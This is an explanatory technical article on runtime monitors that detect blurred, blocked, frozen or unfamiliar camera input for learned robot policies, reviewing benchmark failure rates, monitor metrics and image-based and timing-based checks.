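# Detecting degraded or unfamiliar camera input so that a robot can stop safely

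## What a camera monitor has to catch

Many robots now choose their movements from camera images using a *policy*, a learned program that takes in images and other readings, such as joint angles, and outputs actions. For robot arms, the most discussed kind is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which is built on a vision-language model and takes a written instruction ("put the bowl on the plate") along with the images. A policy outputs some action whatever image it receives, so if dirt covers the lens or the video feed stalls, the arm keeps moving unless another component, the *runtime monitor*, intervenes. The monitor watches the input or the policy while the robot works and can raise an alarm, after which the robot may pause, slow down, stop, or hand over control to a person or a simpler controller.

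Camera monitors are part of a wider effort to make learned robots dependable as well as capable. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that a good demonstration is not enough, because a deployed policy meets conditions its training did not cover and its small errors compound.

### One pass through the control loop

The camera exposes a frame. The policy receives that frame, often along with one from a second camera on the robot's wrist, the joint readings and the instruction. Its neural network converts the image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network, and the final layers convert the result into an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and then the policy takes a new image and plans again.

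*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) describes this as a prediction of *H* actions, of which the robot executes the first *R* (*R* ≤ *H*) before it queries the policy again. While those *R* actions run, no new image influences the motion. If someone covers the lens just after the policy has read a frame, the motion is therefore unaffected until the next query, when it may change abruptly.

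A monitor can check the raw image, the embedding or the actions in this loop. Tests on the raw image are independent of the policy and can run on every frame, but they provide no information about the task. The embedding reflects what the policy has extracted from the image, and engineers can compare it with the embeddings of the training data. The actions come last, so a fault that leaves them unchanged is probably harmless for the moment. If a fault makes successive plans contradict each other, it is probably harmful.

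### Degraded, late and unfamiliar images

Blur, darkness, glare, dirt and a blocked lens all produce *degraded input*, an image with less information about the scene or wrong information. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026), Lee, Seo and colleagues created such faults on a small tabletop arm by switching off the room lights or covering the overhead camera with a mesh partway through a task. With the lights off, none of the methods they compared made meaningful progress at stacking blocks. Mobile robots face the same faults and others. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for indoor navigation, includes spatter from dust or liquid on the lens, flare from lamps and sunlight, and sensor noise from dim rooms.

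A late or frozen feed is also degraded input, but it can't be detected from a single frame, because a frame can be sharp and well lit and still show the scene as it was a moment ago. For example, an arm may be carrying a box to a shelf while the newest frame still shows the gripper above the table. In *LIBERO-VPro*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2026) created a mild version of this problem on a real arm by delaying one of its two cameras by one planning cycle.

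The remaining faults involve a clear image of an unfamiliar scene. Input unlike the policy's training data is usually called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), whether or not the image is technically good. In another of their real-robot tests, Li and colleagues left the camera working normally but moved the target object a little to one side and put a different object in its old place. π0.5, a widely used VLA, had succeeded in all ten normal attempts at each of two tasks. After the change, it succeeded once in ten attempts at picking and placing and never at moving a box. A camera knocked out of position also belongs in this category, since its image is still clear and only the viewpoint is new.

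A second camera does not reliably make up for a blocked one. When Li and colleagues hid the target from the fixed camera but left it visible to the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in three of ten trials on the first task and none on the second. The samples are small, but the results agree with the group's much larger simulations.

### How much visual faults harm current policies

Most of the figures come from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten policies that do LIBERO tasks, changed one aspect of the simulation at a time and counted how many *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task) still succeeded. Five of the ten policies give a fair picture:

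| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed | Image noise or blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |

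Moving the camera reduces success the most. Some of the moves put the camera up to twice as far from the scene as it was originally, so the column overstates the effect of a bumped mount. The two OpenVLA-OFT rows show how much a wrist camera helps when only the fixed camera's view changes. Fei and colleagues checked this by feeding the policies black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but three policies still reached 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% when only the fixed camera was black.

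Newer policies score better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.6% for π0.5 over all the changes in the benchmark and 86.7% under image noise, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall rate of 87.8% for its own policy. These scores don't show that blur is a solved problem, because the benchmark corrupts only the fixed camera's image and leaves the wrist camera's clean, as Lee and colleagues point out. When they corrupted both cameras' images, starting partway through the task, Gaussian blur cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, from 71.5% to 25.0%, and that of GR00T N1.7, a larger one from Nvidia, from 81.5% to 46.0%. Fog reduced SmolVLA's rate to 46.0% but GR00T N1.7's only to 78.0%.

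In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of each fault and ran 200 rollouts at every level. The table shows success at the mildest and strongest settings for three of their seven policies.

| Fault, from mildest to strongest | π0.5 (97.0% when clean) | OpenVLA-OFT (92.5%) | TBD-VLA (95.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 65.0% → 0.5% | 56.0% → 2.0% | 65.5% → 64.5% |
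| Defocus blur | 72.5% → 0.0% | 68.0% → 1.5% | 69.0% → 55.5% |
| Blocked area, 10% to 40% of the image | 62.0% → 21.5% | 41.5% → 7.5% | 52.0% → 19.0% |
| Liquid on the lens, 5% to 36% of the image | 70.5% → 53.5% | 52.0% → 26.0% | 63.5% → 49.5% |
| Brighter or darker scene | 74.0% → 74.5% | 68.5% → 65.0% | 62.5% → 66.5% |
| Camera knocked, by up to 5° to up to 15° | 68.5% → 31.5% | 58.5% → 29.5% | 66.5% → 49.5% |

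Part of the drop from the clean figure to the mildest setting may come from the test set-up, because π0.5 falls from 97.0% to 74.5% even with JPEG compression at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice. The change from mild to strong settings is therefore more reliable.

In the table, the motion blur that reduces π0.5 to one success in 200 barely changes TBD-VLA's success rate, so how much blur is dangerous depends on the policy. Retraining can also change how much degradation a policy tolerates. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations recorded under varied conditions, and its success rate under image noise rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. An image test tuned for one policy may therefore be too strict or too lax once that policy is retrained or replaced.

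The boundary between usable and unusable camera input can be sharp. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) tested visual SLAM, the software a vehicle or mobile robot uses to map its surroundings and locate itself from camera images. One common method of tracking points from frame to frame remained stable in simulated rain of 50 mm per hour but failed completely at 200 mm per hour. In fog at night, a 3-metre change in visibility increased one system's position error about 93-fold. They suggest using such boundaries to decide when a vehicle should slow down or make a controlled stop. This is sensible, but a monitor would have very little warning when the boundary is that narrow.

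### Bad image, unfamiliar image, failing robot

It is tempting to treat "is the image bad?", "is the image unfamiliar?" and "will the robot fail?" as one question. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT under changed lighting show why familiarity and failure have to stay apart:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original lighting) | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Unfamiliar (changed lighting) | 85.8% | 14.2% |

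A perfect detector of unfamiliar lighting would raise an alarm on the whole bottom row of the table, and about six in seven of those alarms would interrupt a robot that was going to succeed. A change that the policy handles without failing is called a *benign shift*. The same detector would miss the failures in the top row. Seligmann and colleagues give one reason for such failures, which is that a policy can generate inconsistent actions without any visible anomaly in the scene.

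Both rows include good and bad images. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 93.4% of rollouts in which a mask hid part or all of the target object, but in only 22.3% of those with a flawless image and a competing object in the target's usual place. A check for blocked regions would have raised alarms in the first group, where π0.5 usually succeeded, and missed the failures in the second. Where and when information is missing matters more than how much is missing. Masking the gripper did more harm than masking the object, and blanking the image during the grasp did less harm than blanking it while the arm was reaching or carrying. The effect of a degraded image also depends on the task. In one table in *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the success rate under severity-5 fog was 98.6% on LIBERO's object-picking tasks and 17.8% on its long, multi-stage tasks.

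In the masked-object result, the arm probably succeeds because the object is where it was in training and the policy has in effect memorised its location. Stopping such a robot seems prudent, but by the usual definition it is a *false alarm*, an alarm when the robot would have continued safely and finished its task. The opposite error is a *missed hazard*, a dangerous degradation or coming failure for which no alarm comes in time. These errors are harder to count on LIBERO because its checker records only whether the task was done, so a rollout can count as a success even if the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the bowl.

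### Measuring a monitor

At each step a monitor computes a *score*, higher meaning more suspicious, and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. Take an invented test of 100 rollouts, 20 of which end in failure:

| | Robot fails | Robot succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *true-positive rate*, or recall, is the share of failures that set off an alarm (16/20, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of successful rollouts that set one off (8/80, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that were set off by failures (16/24, or 67%).

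Precision depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If the same monitor runs on a better robot that fails only 20 times in 1,000 rollouts, it still catches 80% of the failures, or 16. But it also raises false alarms on 10% of the 980 successes, or 98, so precision drops to 16/114, or 14%. Operators who answer those alarms will feel that the monitor has become worse, though its detection rate and false alarm rate haven't changed.

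These numbers hold for one threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but also interrupts more successes. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, the *AUROC*. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The invented test has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 with no ties would mean the failed rollout scores higher in 1,440 of them. AUROC doesn't account for when an alarm occurs, so an alarm after the arm has dropped the cup can count as much as one three seconds earlier.

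An AUROC also means little unless one knows what the monitor was supposed to separate. A perfect blur meter, tested on an equal mix of rollouts with the mildest and strongest motion blur from Chen and colleagues, would separate strong blur from mild with an AUROC of 1. Based on the success rates at those two blur levels, its AUROC for separating failed rollouts from successful ones would be about 0.87 with π0.5 and about 0.51 with TBD-VLA, which is barely above chance.

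## Checking single images for blur, darkness and blocked lenses

Simple image checks are worth running, although even a perfect blur meter would hardly help to predict when TBD-VLA fails. The checks take about a millisecond per frame on an ordinary processor, and they can detect extreme cases, such as a cap left on the lens, where the image is useless to any policy. Much of the evidence about them comes from video surveillance, where a covered or defocused camera may be a sign of sabotage.

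### Brightness

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a *histogram* counts how many pixels have each value. Covering the lens gives most pixels one of a few dark values. Glare pushes pixels to 255, the highest value the camera can record, and any detail in those *saturated* pixels is lost. The simplest check measures the share of pixels near 0 and the share at 255, and raises an alarm if either is too large. The limit has to suit the scene. For example, a white tabletop under a strong lamp may saturate a third of the image while the objects on it stay clearly visible, so a limit of 30% would cause a false alarm.

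*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016) describes rules of this kind for an agricultural stereo camera. One rule required more than 10% of the possible brightness values, or at least 26 of 256, to occur in the image. Another required a minimum spread in the histogram. A further rule used a landmark, a white square with a black cross, placed in the lower part of the camera's view. The camera's software combines the images from its two lenses into a cloud of 3D points, and the rule required more than 900 points in the region where the landmark should be. Those points appear only if the lenses, the focus and the software all work, so the rule tested all three together.

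The histogram rules detected a completely covered lens, and the software then stopped analysing the images. When the researchers covered only part of a lens, none of the rules detected it. The histogram rules probably failed because half a view of a field still contains far more than 26 shades of grey, and enough of the landmark presumably stayed visible to produce its 900 points. The paper shows example images but gives no error rates, so it is mainly of historical interest, although much newer detectors still miss partial covers.

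Another way to summarise a histogram is its *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of pixels at each brightness value. An image of a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 shades equally has 8 bits. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (Hagui, Mahjoub and Boukhris, 2016) compares several methods, one of which divides the entropy of each frame by that of an earlier frame and raises an alarm when the ratio drops too far. This method detects a hand suddenly placed over the lens but not dust that builds up over a week.

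On 41 video clips, the entropy method had a detection rate of 71.5%, compared with 95.2% for a method that tracks changes in the outlines of objects and 97.2% for a combination of several methods. The "false detection rates" in the same comparison are almost all 100% minus the detection rate, so they don't show how often each method would raise an alarm on a clean view. Hagui and colleagues report that a large object moving in front of the camera causes errors in the entropy method. A robot's wrist camera would have this problem constantly, since the gripper and whatever it holds are always close to the lens.

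### Sharpness

A histogram can't detect blur reliably, because a blurred image may contain much the same shades as a sharp one. The usual blur check instead measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. It applies the *Laplacian*, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

*L*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*x*+1, *y*) + *I*(*x*−1, *y*) + *I*(*x*, *y*+1) + *I*(*x*, *y*−1) − 4 *I*(*x*, *y*)

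Here *I* is the brightness. The check computes the variance of *L* over the *N* pixels of the image, (1/*N*) Σ (*L* − mean of *L*)². A low variance suggests blur, so a monitor that treats high scores as suspicious has to reverse the scale.

A single row of pixels is enough to see how this works. In one dimension, the Laplacian is the left neighbour plus the right neighbour minus twice the pixel, which is also called the second difference. A row of four pixels has two pixels with neighbours on both sides:

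| Row of pixels | What it shows | Second differences | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 255, 255 | A sharp edge | 255, −255 | 65,025 |
| 0, 85, 170, 255 | The same edge, blurred | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | A blank wall in perfect focus | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the typical false alarm. The check can't distinguish a blurred image from a sharp image of something plain, so a robot arm reaching towards a white cupboard door may set off the alarm even though its camera is working properly.

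This also makes thresholds hard to transfer. In *Acquisition of high-quality images for camera calibration in robotics applications*, Linder, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025) considered several blur measures, including this one, for automatically picking sharp frames out of videos. They had difficulty finding one that worked with different cameras, lenses and scenes without manual threshold adjustment, so they instead had the operator hold the calibration board still and say "Capture!".

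### Blur caused by the robot's own motion

A camera collects light for a short time, the *exposure time*, and anything that moves across the image during that time leaves a streak. The length of the streak follows from simple geometry. A point at sideways position *X* and distance *Z* from the camera appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length measured in pixels. If the camera moves sideways at speed *v* for an exposure time *t*, then *X* changes by *vt*, and the streak is

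blur in pixels = *f* × *v* × *t* / *Z*

With a focal length of 600 pixels, a speed of 0.5 m/s, an exposure of 20 ms and an object 0.5 m away, the blur is 600 × 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 12 pixels. The same movement 10 cm from the object gives 60 pixels of blur, while slowing to 0.1 m/s at the original distance gives 2.4 pixels. A fast arm therefore blurs the images from its own wrist camera, most of all when it is close to the object it is about to touch.

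Moving straight ahead causes less blur. If the camera advances by *d* during the exposure, a point *r* pixels from the centre of the image shifts outwards by *rd*/(*Z* − *d*). For the same arm, *d* is 1 cm, so a point 200 pixels from the centre blurs by about 4 pixels and a target at the centre stays sharp. Turning the wrist causes more blur, because at 1 radian per second (57° per second) everything near the centre blurs by about 600 × 1 × 0.02 = 12 pixels at any distance.

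Hefny and colleagues used the forward-motion geometry to add realistic blur to driving videos. They estimate the distance of every pixel and smear it along the path it would take during the exposure. In one of their settings, the car travels at 50 km/h with a 50 ms exposure, so it advances 0.69 m during each exposure. Their model leaves out the car's turns and the motion of other objects, so it covers only part of the blur a real vehicle would produce, and even less of the blur from a robot arm.

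A shorter exposure reduces blur but lets in less light. The camera can compensate by amplifying the signal, which adds noise. Linder and colleagues point out that motion blur is often worse in factories and warehouses because of the difficult lighting. The cheap cameras they wanted to use showed either blur or heavy noise even in daylight.

*LOVON* (Peng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the blur that occurs when a walking robot's steps shake its camera. An object detector finds the target in each frame, and a small network turns the target's position into walking commands. Before each frame reaches the detector, a filter calculates the variance of its Laplacian. If the variance is below 150, the filter replaces the frame with the last clear one. The researchers chose this threshold after having a robot walk towards a backpack, a chair or a person at 0.3 to 0.7 m/s with a camera that updated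 about 15 times a second. The filter increased the share of usable frames by about 15%, and by 25% when they also smoothed the detector's confidence over time.

The filter helped more when the target was harder to recognise. From 6 m away, the robot took 83 seconds on average to find the backpack without the filter and 33 seconds with it. For the chair, the time fell from 45 to 31 seconds. For the person, whom the detector recognised easily, it stayed at about 26 seconds. The filter alone therefore made the backpack search about 2.5 times faster. Peng and colleagues report a fivefold improvement for the backpack, but they compare the full system with a version that lacked both the filter and one of the search behaviours.

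When a filter replaces blurred frames, the robot acts on old images, which is also dangerous. At 0.7 m/s and 15 frames per second, the robot walks almost 5 cm for every frame replaced. The replacements are sharp by design, so an image check placed after the filter will not detect a problem. A monitor should check the original frames and count how many the filter discards in a row.

Noise makes the Laplacian filter less reliable in dark images. If every pixel of a blank image varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the four-neighbour Laplacian is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16)σ² = 20σ², because each neighbour has a weight of 1 and the pixel itself a weight of −4. A standard deviation of 3 brightness levels gives a variance of 180, so a noisy blank image would count as clear at a threshold of 150.

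### Comparing the image with a clean view

A plain scene causes fewer false alarms if the monitor compares each image with a clean one from the same camera, because it then checks how much detail has been lost rather than how much is present. One method in Hagui and colleagues' comparison uses the first frame of the video as the clean image. It counts the components that represent fine detail in each image and raises an alarm if the count falls below 70% of the first frame's. But a fixed reference becomes outdated when the daylight changes or someone rearranges the table.

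Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, keep the reference up to date. For every frame their detector calculates the mean brightness and the *texture*, which is the average difference between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. The reference is the average of both numbers over the last 12 clean frames. To count as a covered lens, a frame has to meet all of these conditions:

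- Its texture is below 45% of the reference.
- Its mean brightness differs from the reference by more than 20 levels but no more than 45.
- Its mean brightness is between 60 and 120.

The detector then compares a 32 × 32 grid of brightness values with a clean grid and cancels the alarm if the pattern looks like a change in lighting. A separate rule reacts to sudden jumps in brightness of more than 80 levels.

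If the reference has a texture of 10 and a brightness of 100, a hand over the lens that reduces these to 2 and 70 sets off the alarm. A lens that slips out of focus may reduce the texture to 3 but leave the brightness at 100, which sets off no alarm. The upper limits create another gap. If a black cap takes a fairly dark scene from a brightness of 80 to 5, the change of 75 is too large for the cover rule and too small for the jump rule, so the detector raises no alarm with these settings. A simple darkness check like the one described above would close this gap.

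The detector never adds a frame to the reference while an alarm is active. Otherwise, the reference would gradually adapt to a lens that stays covered. When Ma and colleagues let every frame update the reference, the alarm stopped in every test sequence where the lens stayed covered. The alarm continued in all of these sequences when they used only clean frames.

The main test used short clips from eight background videos with faults added by computer, and there were 80 sequences for each condition. The table shows how often four of the methods raised an alarm.

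| Method | Lens covered | Scene replaced | Lights changed | Nothing wrong | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture loss alone | 96.3% | 31.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Difference between histograms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.0% | 21.3% |
| Difference between frames | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 96.3% |
| Full detector | 93.8% | 48.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Comparing histograms or whole frames detects every replaced scene and nearly every covered lens, but it also raises an alarm whenever someone switches on a light. The full detector avoids most of these false alarms. However, the texture test alone detects slightly more covered lenses and reacts to even fewer lighting changes. The full detector outperforms it only on sequences in which a different scene suddenly replaces the original.

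The artificial covers in this test changed the brightness by 24 to 40 levels, which is inside the range the detector accepts, so the 93.8% is close to a best case. Ma and colleagues also ran the detector on about 4.5 million frames from two real surveillance cameras, to which the dataset's makers had added tampering. It detected 8 of the 192 covered-lens events. Only 9 of the 192 met the detector's conditions, and it found 6 of those. On a set of still photographs with real obstructions, it recognised 19.5% to 38.6% of the blocked lenses, but raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the normal pictures.

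The paper acknowledges that its detector does not cover a camera that someone has turned or shifted, a loss of focus that leaves the brightness unchanged, or a small object covering part of the lens. It classes objects close to the lens as ambiguous and says these cases need field testing. To detect a moved camera, the researchers tried matching distinctive points between the current image and the clean image. This detected all six moved cameras but also raised false alarms on three of six normal clips.

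A learned detector can fail on a camera it was not trained on. Ma and colleagues trained the last layer of a standard image network to recognise tampering on one camera. On later days from the same camera, it detected 89.0% of the tampered frames, with false alarms on 4.9% of the normal ones. On a second camera, it detected no tampered frames at any threshold that kept false alarms below 5%.

All of these tests used surveillance footage. The method suits a robot's overhead camera much better than its wrist camera, because the texture in the wrist camera's view drops sharply every time the gripper approaches a plain cardboard box. Even with a fixed camera, the false alarm rate is uncertain. The detector raised no alarm in about nine hours of normal video, but the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours.

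### Quality scores and multimodal models

An engineer can use a *no-reference* quality network instead of separate rules for darkness and blur. It gives each image an overall quality score without comparing it to a clean version. Most such networks learn to predict how good people think a picture looks, as *Distortion-Resilient Robotic Imitation Learning for Autonomous Cable Routing* (2026) points out, but a robot may need different qualities in an image.

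In *Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (2024), researchers gave a UR5, a common industrial arm, distorted images while it tried to pick up an object, and measured how far it ended up from the position where a human expert had succeeded. Darkening and compression affected the arm more than noise did, although noise bothers human viewers a great deal. The cable-routing researchers therefore rated real images from several cameras by how the robot behaved when it used them, and trained their quality network on those ratings. These ratings are a better target than human taste, but they tie the score to one robot and its policy. Motion blur affected π0.5 and TBD-VLA very differently, which suggests that such ratings may not carry over to another policy.

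*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general multimodal models, which take in images and answer in words, can notice a covered lens without special training. The test used 47 hours of first-person video, most of it recorded by visually impaired people. The models had to give 21 kinds of warning at the right moment, including one for camera obstruction and one for "camera content anomaly". Recall is the share of events during which the model gave any warning. The combined score, out of 100, also reflects whether the warning was correct.

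| Model | Obstruction: recall | Obstruction: combined score | Content anomaly: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 67.7% | 28.9 | 46.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.2% | 26.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.6% | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| LiveCC | 90.7% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 25.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 27.1 | 63.6 |

No model scored above 28.9 for obstruction. LiveCC has the highest recall because it comments on the video almost continuously, so some comment nearly always falls within the right period. Recall in this test doesn't penalise false alarms, so even the 68.2% may overstate performance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Speed is also a problem. On a single data-centre graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured about 4.6 seconds per answer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 15.5 seconds for InternVL3.5 with 32 frames as input.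 A multimodal model could still be useful for checking the cameras before work starts, when a few seconds don't matter.

### Where the dirt is

The checks so far mostly reduce the image to one or two numbers, which don't show where the damage is. In a 640 × 480 image, the gripper and the object it is reaching for might fill a square of 80 × 80 pixels. A greasy smear over this square affects 2.1% of the image, while a smear of 320 × 240 pixels in one corner affects 25%. If the texture is spread evenly and each smear wipes it out completely, the average texture falls by the same percentages. The corner smear lowers the average twelve times as much, though it may hide only an empty part of the table. Both drops are well below the 55% loss that Ma and colleagues' detector requires.

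A lens smear that covers the gripper is probably more likely to make the robot fail than one that covers the object. In simulations by Li and colleagues, hiding the gripper did more harm, perhaps because the policy needs the gripper in view to correct its approach.

Hefny and colleagues found that the amount of dirt also poorly predicts how much it harms visual SLAM. They simulated dirt as soft-edged dark spots that stay in the same place from frame to frame. With 150 spots, one system's position error rose from 13.3 to 13.4 cm on an outdoor driving video, but from 1.0 to 6.0 cm on an indoor one. The videos also differed in camera type, so the location of the spots may not be the only reason. With dirt on the indoor video, the software could match only 115 points between frames, down from 207, yet the average point stayed trackable for longer. Hefny and colleagues think this is because the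 spots happened to cover the weaker points.

Cameras on the outside of a car regularly collect mud, dust and water, so car developers train networks to detect the dirt directly. The training images are taken through dirty lenses, and people mark the dirty areas in them. The trained network then marks the dirt in new images, either pixel by pixel or in larger tiles, which produces a map instead of a single score. On a robot arm, a monitor could compare this map with the gripper's position in the image, calculated from the joint angles and the camera's position. It could then treat a smear over the gripper as much more serious than the same smear in the corner. However, the network needs examples of dirty lenses for training, and the failed transfer between two surveillance cameras suggests that engineers would have to retest it on every new camera.

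A simpler option is to divide the image into tiles and run the clean-reference check on each one. With 48 tiles of 80 × 80 pixels, a smear over the gripper could remove nearly all the texture from one tile while lowering the whole-image average by only 2%. But the arm also moves through the tiles, and a smooth white gripper in front of a patterned cloth lowers the texture just as a smear does, so the monitor has to allow for the arm's position here too. Using more tiles also makes false alarms more likely. If each tile independently raised one on 0.1% of clean frames, at least one of the 48 would do so on 4.7% of them, or more than once a second at 30 frames per second.

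## Checking whether images are fresh and agree with the robot's motion

A frozen camera feed passes every check on single images, because each copy of the last frame is as sharp and familiar as the original. To detect the freeze, a monitor has to compare the image with something that keeps changing, such as the clock, the robot's joint readings or a second camera.

### Why a frozen image can be worse than a black one

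In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) ran two policies on LIBERO while one of the two cameras showed either a black image or a single old frame throughout. The table shows the success rates, each from 450 rollouts.

| Camera input | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Fixed camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Fixed camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
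| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

A frozen image gives the policy wrong information to act on, while a black image contains no information. The two failures differ even more in their physical effects than in their success rates. On one set of tasks, π0.5 produced contact forces above 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row in 36% of rollouts with a frozen wrist camera and in none with a black one.

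For the first 20 steps, or one second, the policies still commanded movements in almost exactly the same direction as in an undisturbed rollout. But with a frozen wrist camera, the commands were almost unrelated to the correct ones by steps 50 to 79. A monitor that checks only the commands would therefore detect little in the first second, while one that detects the frozen image itself might stop the arm before it moves off course.

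Detecting a frozen image is useful even if the robot keeps moving. Suh and colleagues replaced the frozen image's embedding with an average over normal training images. When the fixed camera froze, this cut the share of steps in which a joint exceeded its speed limit from 3.98% to 0.03% in a version of π0.5 without joint readings.

### Timestamps and frame counters

The simplest check subtracts the image's capture time from the current time. If the result exceeds a limit, the image is stale. Checking a frame counter detects lost frames, since a jump from frame 1041 to frame 1044 means two are missing.

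The limit on image age depends on the task and the policy. *RTPolicy* (2026) reports success rates of 94%, 88% and 70% on stacking and covering tasks when the same policy updated its actions 10, 5 and 2 times a second. *VLALagBench* (2026) found that some policies tolerate stale images better than others. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes task-specific freshness limits and notes that an image older than the limit can invalidate a decision even if the software processes it correctly.

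Even healthy cameras have a delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured an offset of 17.7 ms between the actual exposure and the timestamp of a RealSense, a depth camera common in robotics. The image took another 32.8 ms to reach the control program. The total of about 50 ms is close to the 55 ms that *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) measured for a camera of the same make, but *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) gives more than 100 ms for RealSense cameras. A delay limit copied from another robot could therefore raise an alarm on every frame, so engineers should measure the normal delay on their own hardware.

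The camera and the computer also need synchronised clocks. If their clocks drift apart by 20 parts per million, the error reaches 50 ms after about 42 minutes. Some systems avoid this by timestamping each frame on arrival, but then a frame that was stuck in the network for a second looks new. A faulty camera may also resend an old picture with correct new timestamps and counter values. A filter that replaces blurred frames with earlier ones can also make old frames look new unless it keeps their original timestamps.

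How strict the check can be depends on the hardware. The recording equipment in *HiFi-UMI* (2026) keeps its sensors synchronized to within 40 millionths of a second and loses fewer than two frames an hour across six cameras, so even one lost frame would be unusual. *Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Chakraborty, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes farm robots whose video regularly arrives late and at a varying frame rate, so a strict check would stop them constantly.

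### Repeated images

A monitor can also test whether two successive frames are identical. Sensor noise changes some pixels even when the scene is motionless, so an exact copy almost always means that the monitor has received the same frame twice. Suppose that each of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 × 480 image independently has a 1% chance of changing between frames. The chance that none of them changes is 0.99 to the power of 307,200, which is effectively zero.

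A working camera can sometimes produce identical frames. Video compression can remove the noise that normally makes frames differ, a completely black or saturated image may have no visible noise, and a program that reads a 30 Hz camera 60 times a second will get every frame twice. Most simulators add no noise, so a test that works on a real camera may raise false alarms in simulation whenever the robot pauses.

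A test for exact copies can miss a frozen feed, because a video link may compress the same picture again each time with slightly different results. A looser test for nearly identical frames would detect this, but it would also raise an alarm when a working camera views a still scene. Neither test detects a constant delay, because every frame in a delayed feed is new to the monitor.

### Comparing image motion with joint motion

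When an arm moves its wrist camera, the whole image should shift. The monitor can calculate the camera's movement from the joint angles when two images were taken, predict the resulting shift, and compare it with the measured shift. *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (2021) describes this method for a robot-mounted camera. The method ignores the part of the image where the robot's own body is moving.

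For sideways movement, the expected shift follows the formula for motion blur, *f* × *v* × Δ*t* / *Z*, except that Δ*t* is the time between frames instead of the exposure time. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a speed of 0.1 m/s, 30 frames per second and a distance of 0.5 m, the image should shift by 4 pixels per frame, while a frozen feed would not shift at all.

Suppose the monitor requires a mismatch of 3 pixels to rule out measurement error. At any speed, the camera then has to move 3 × 0.5 / 600 m, or 2.5 mm, to produce that mismatch. A slower arm takes longer to move that far, so the monitor detects the fault later. In practice, the camera moves further before detection because it keeps moving between frames and during the computation.

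The method needs a calibrated camera, an estimate of distance and accurate joint readings. *Real-time Perception meets Reactive Motion Generation* (2017) notes that on real robots, the joint readings and the geometric model of the arm are commonly inaccurate, which makes the predicted gripper position wrong. The joint readings must also be from the time the image was taken. The tracker in *Probabilistic Articulated Real-Time Tracking for Robot Manipulation* (2016) stores recent readings and matches each image to the ones from that time. If the timestamps are wrong, the monitor will detect a mismatch whenever the arm moves quickly.

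Other moving objects can cause a mismatch too. *Independent Motion Detection with Event-driven Cameras* (2017) uses the same comparison to find objects that move independently of the robot. A hand crossing the view could cause a false alarm in a monitor that reacts to any mismatch. It would be better to check for an image that stays completely still while the joints move.

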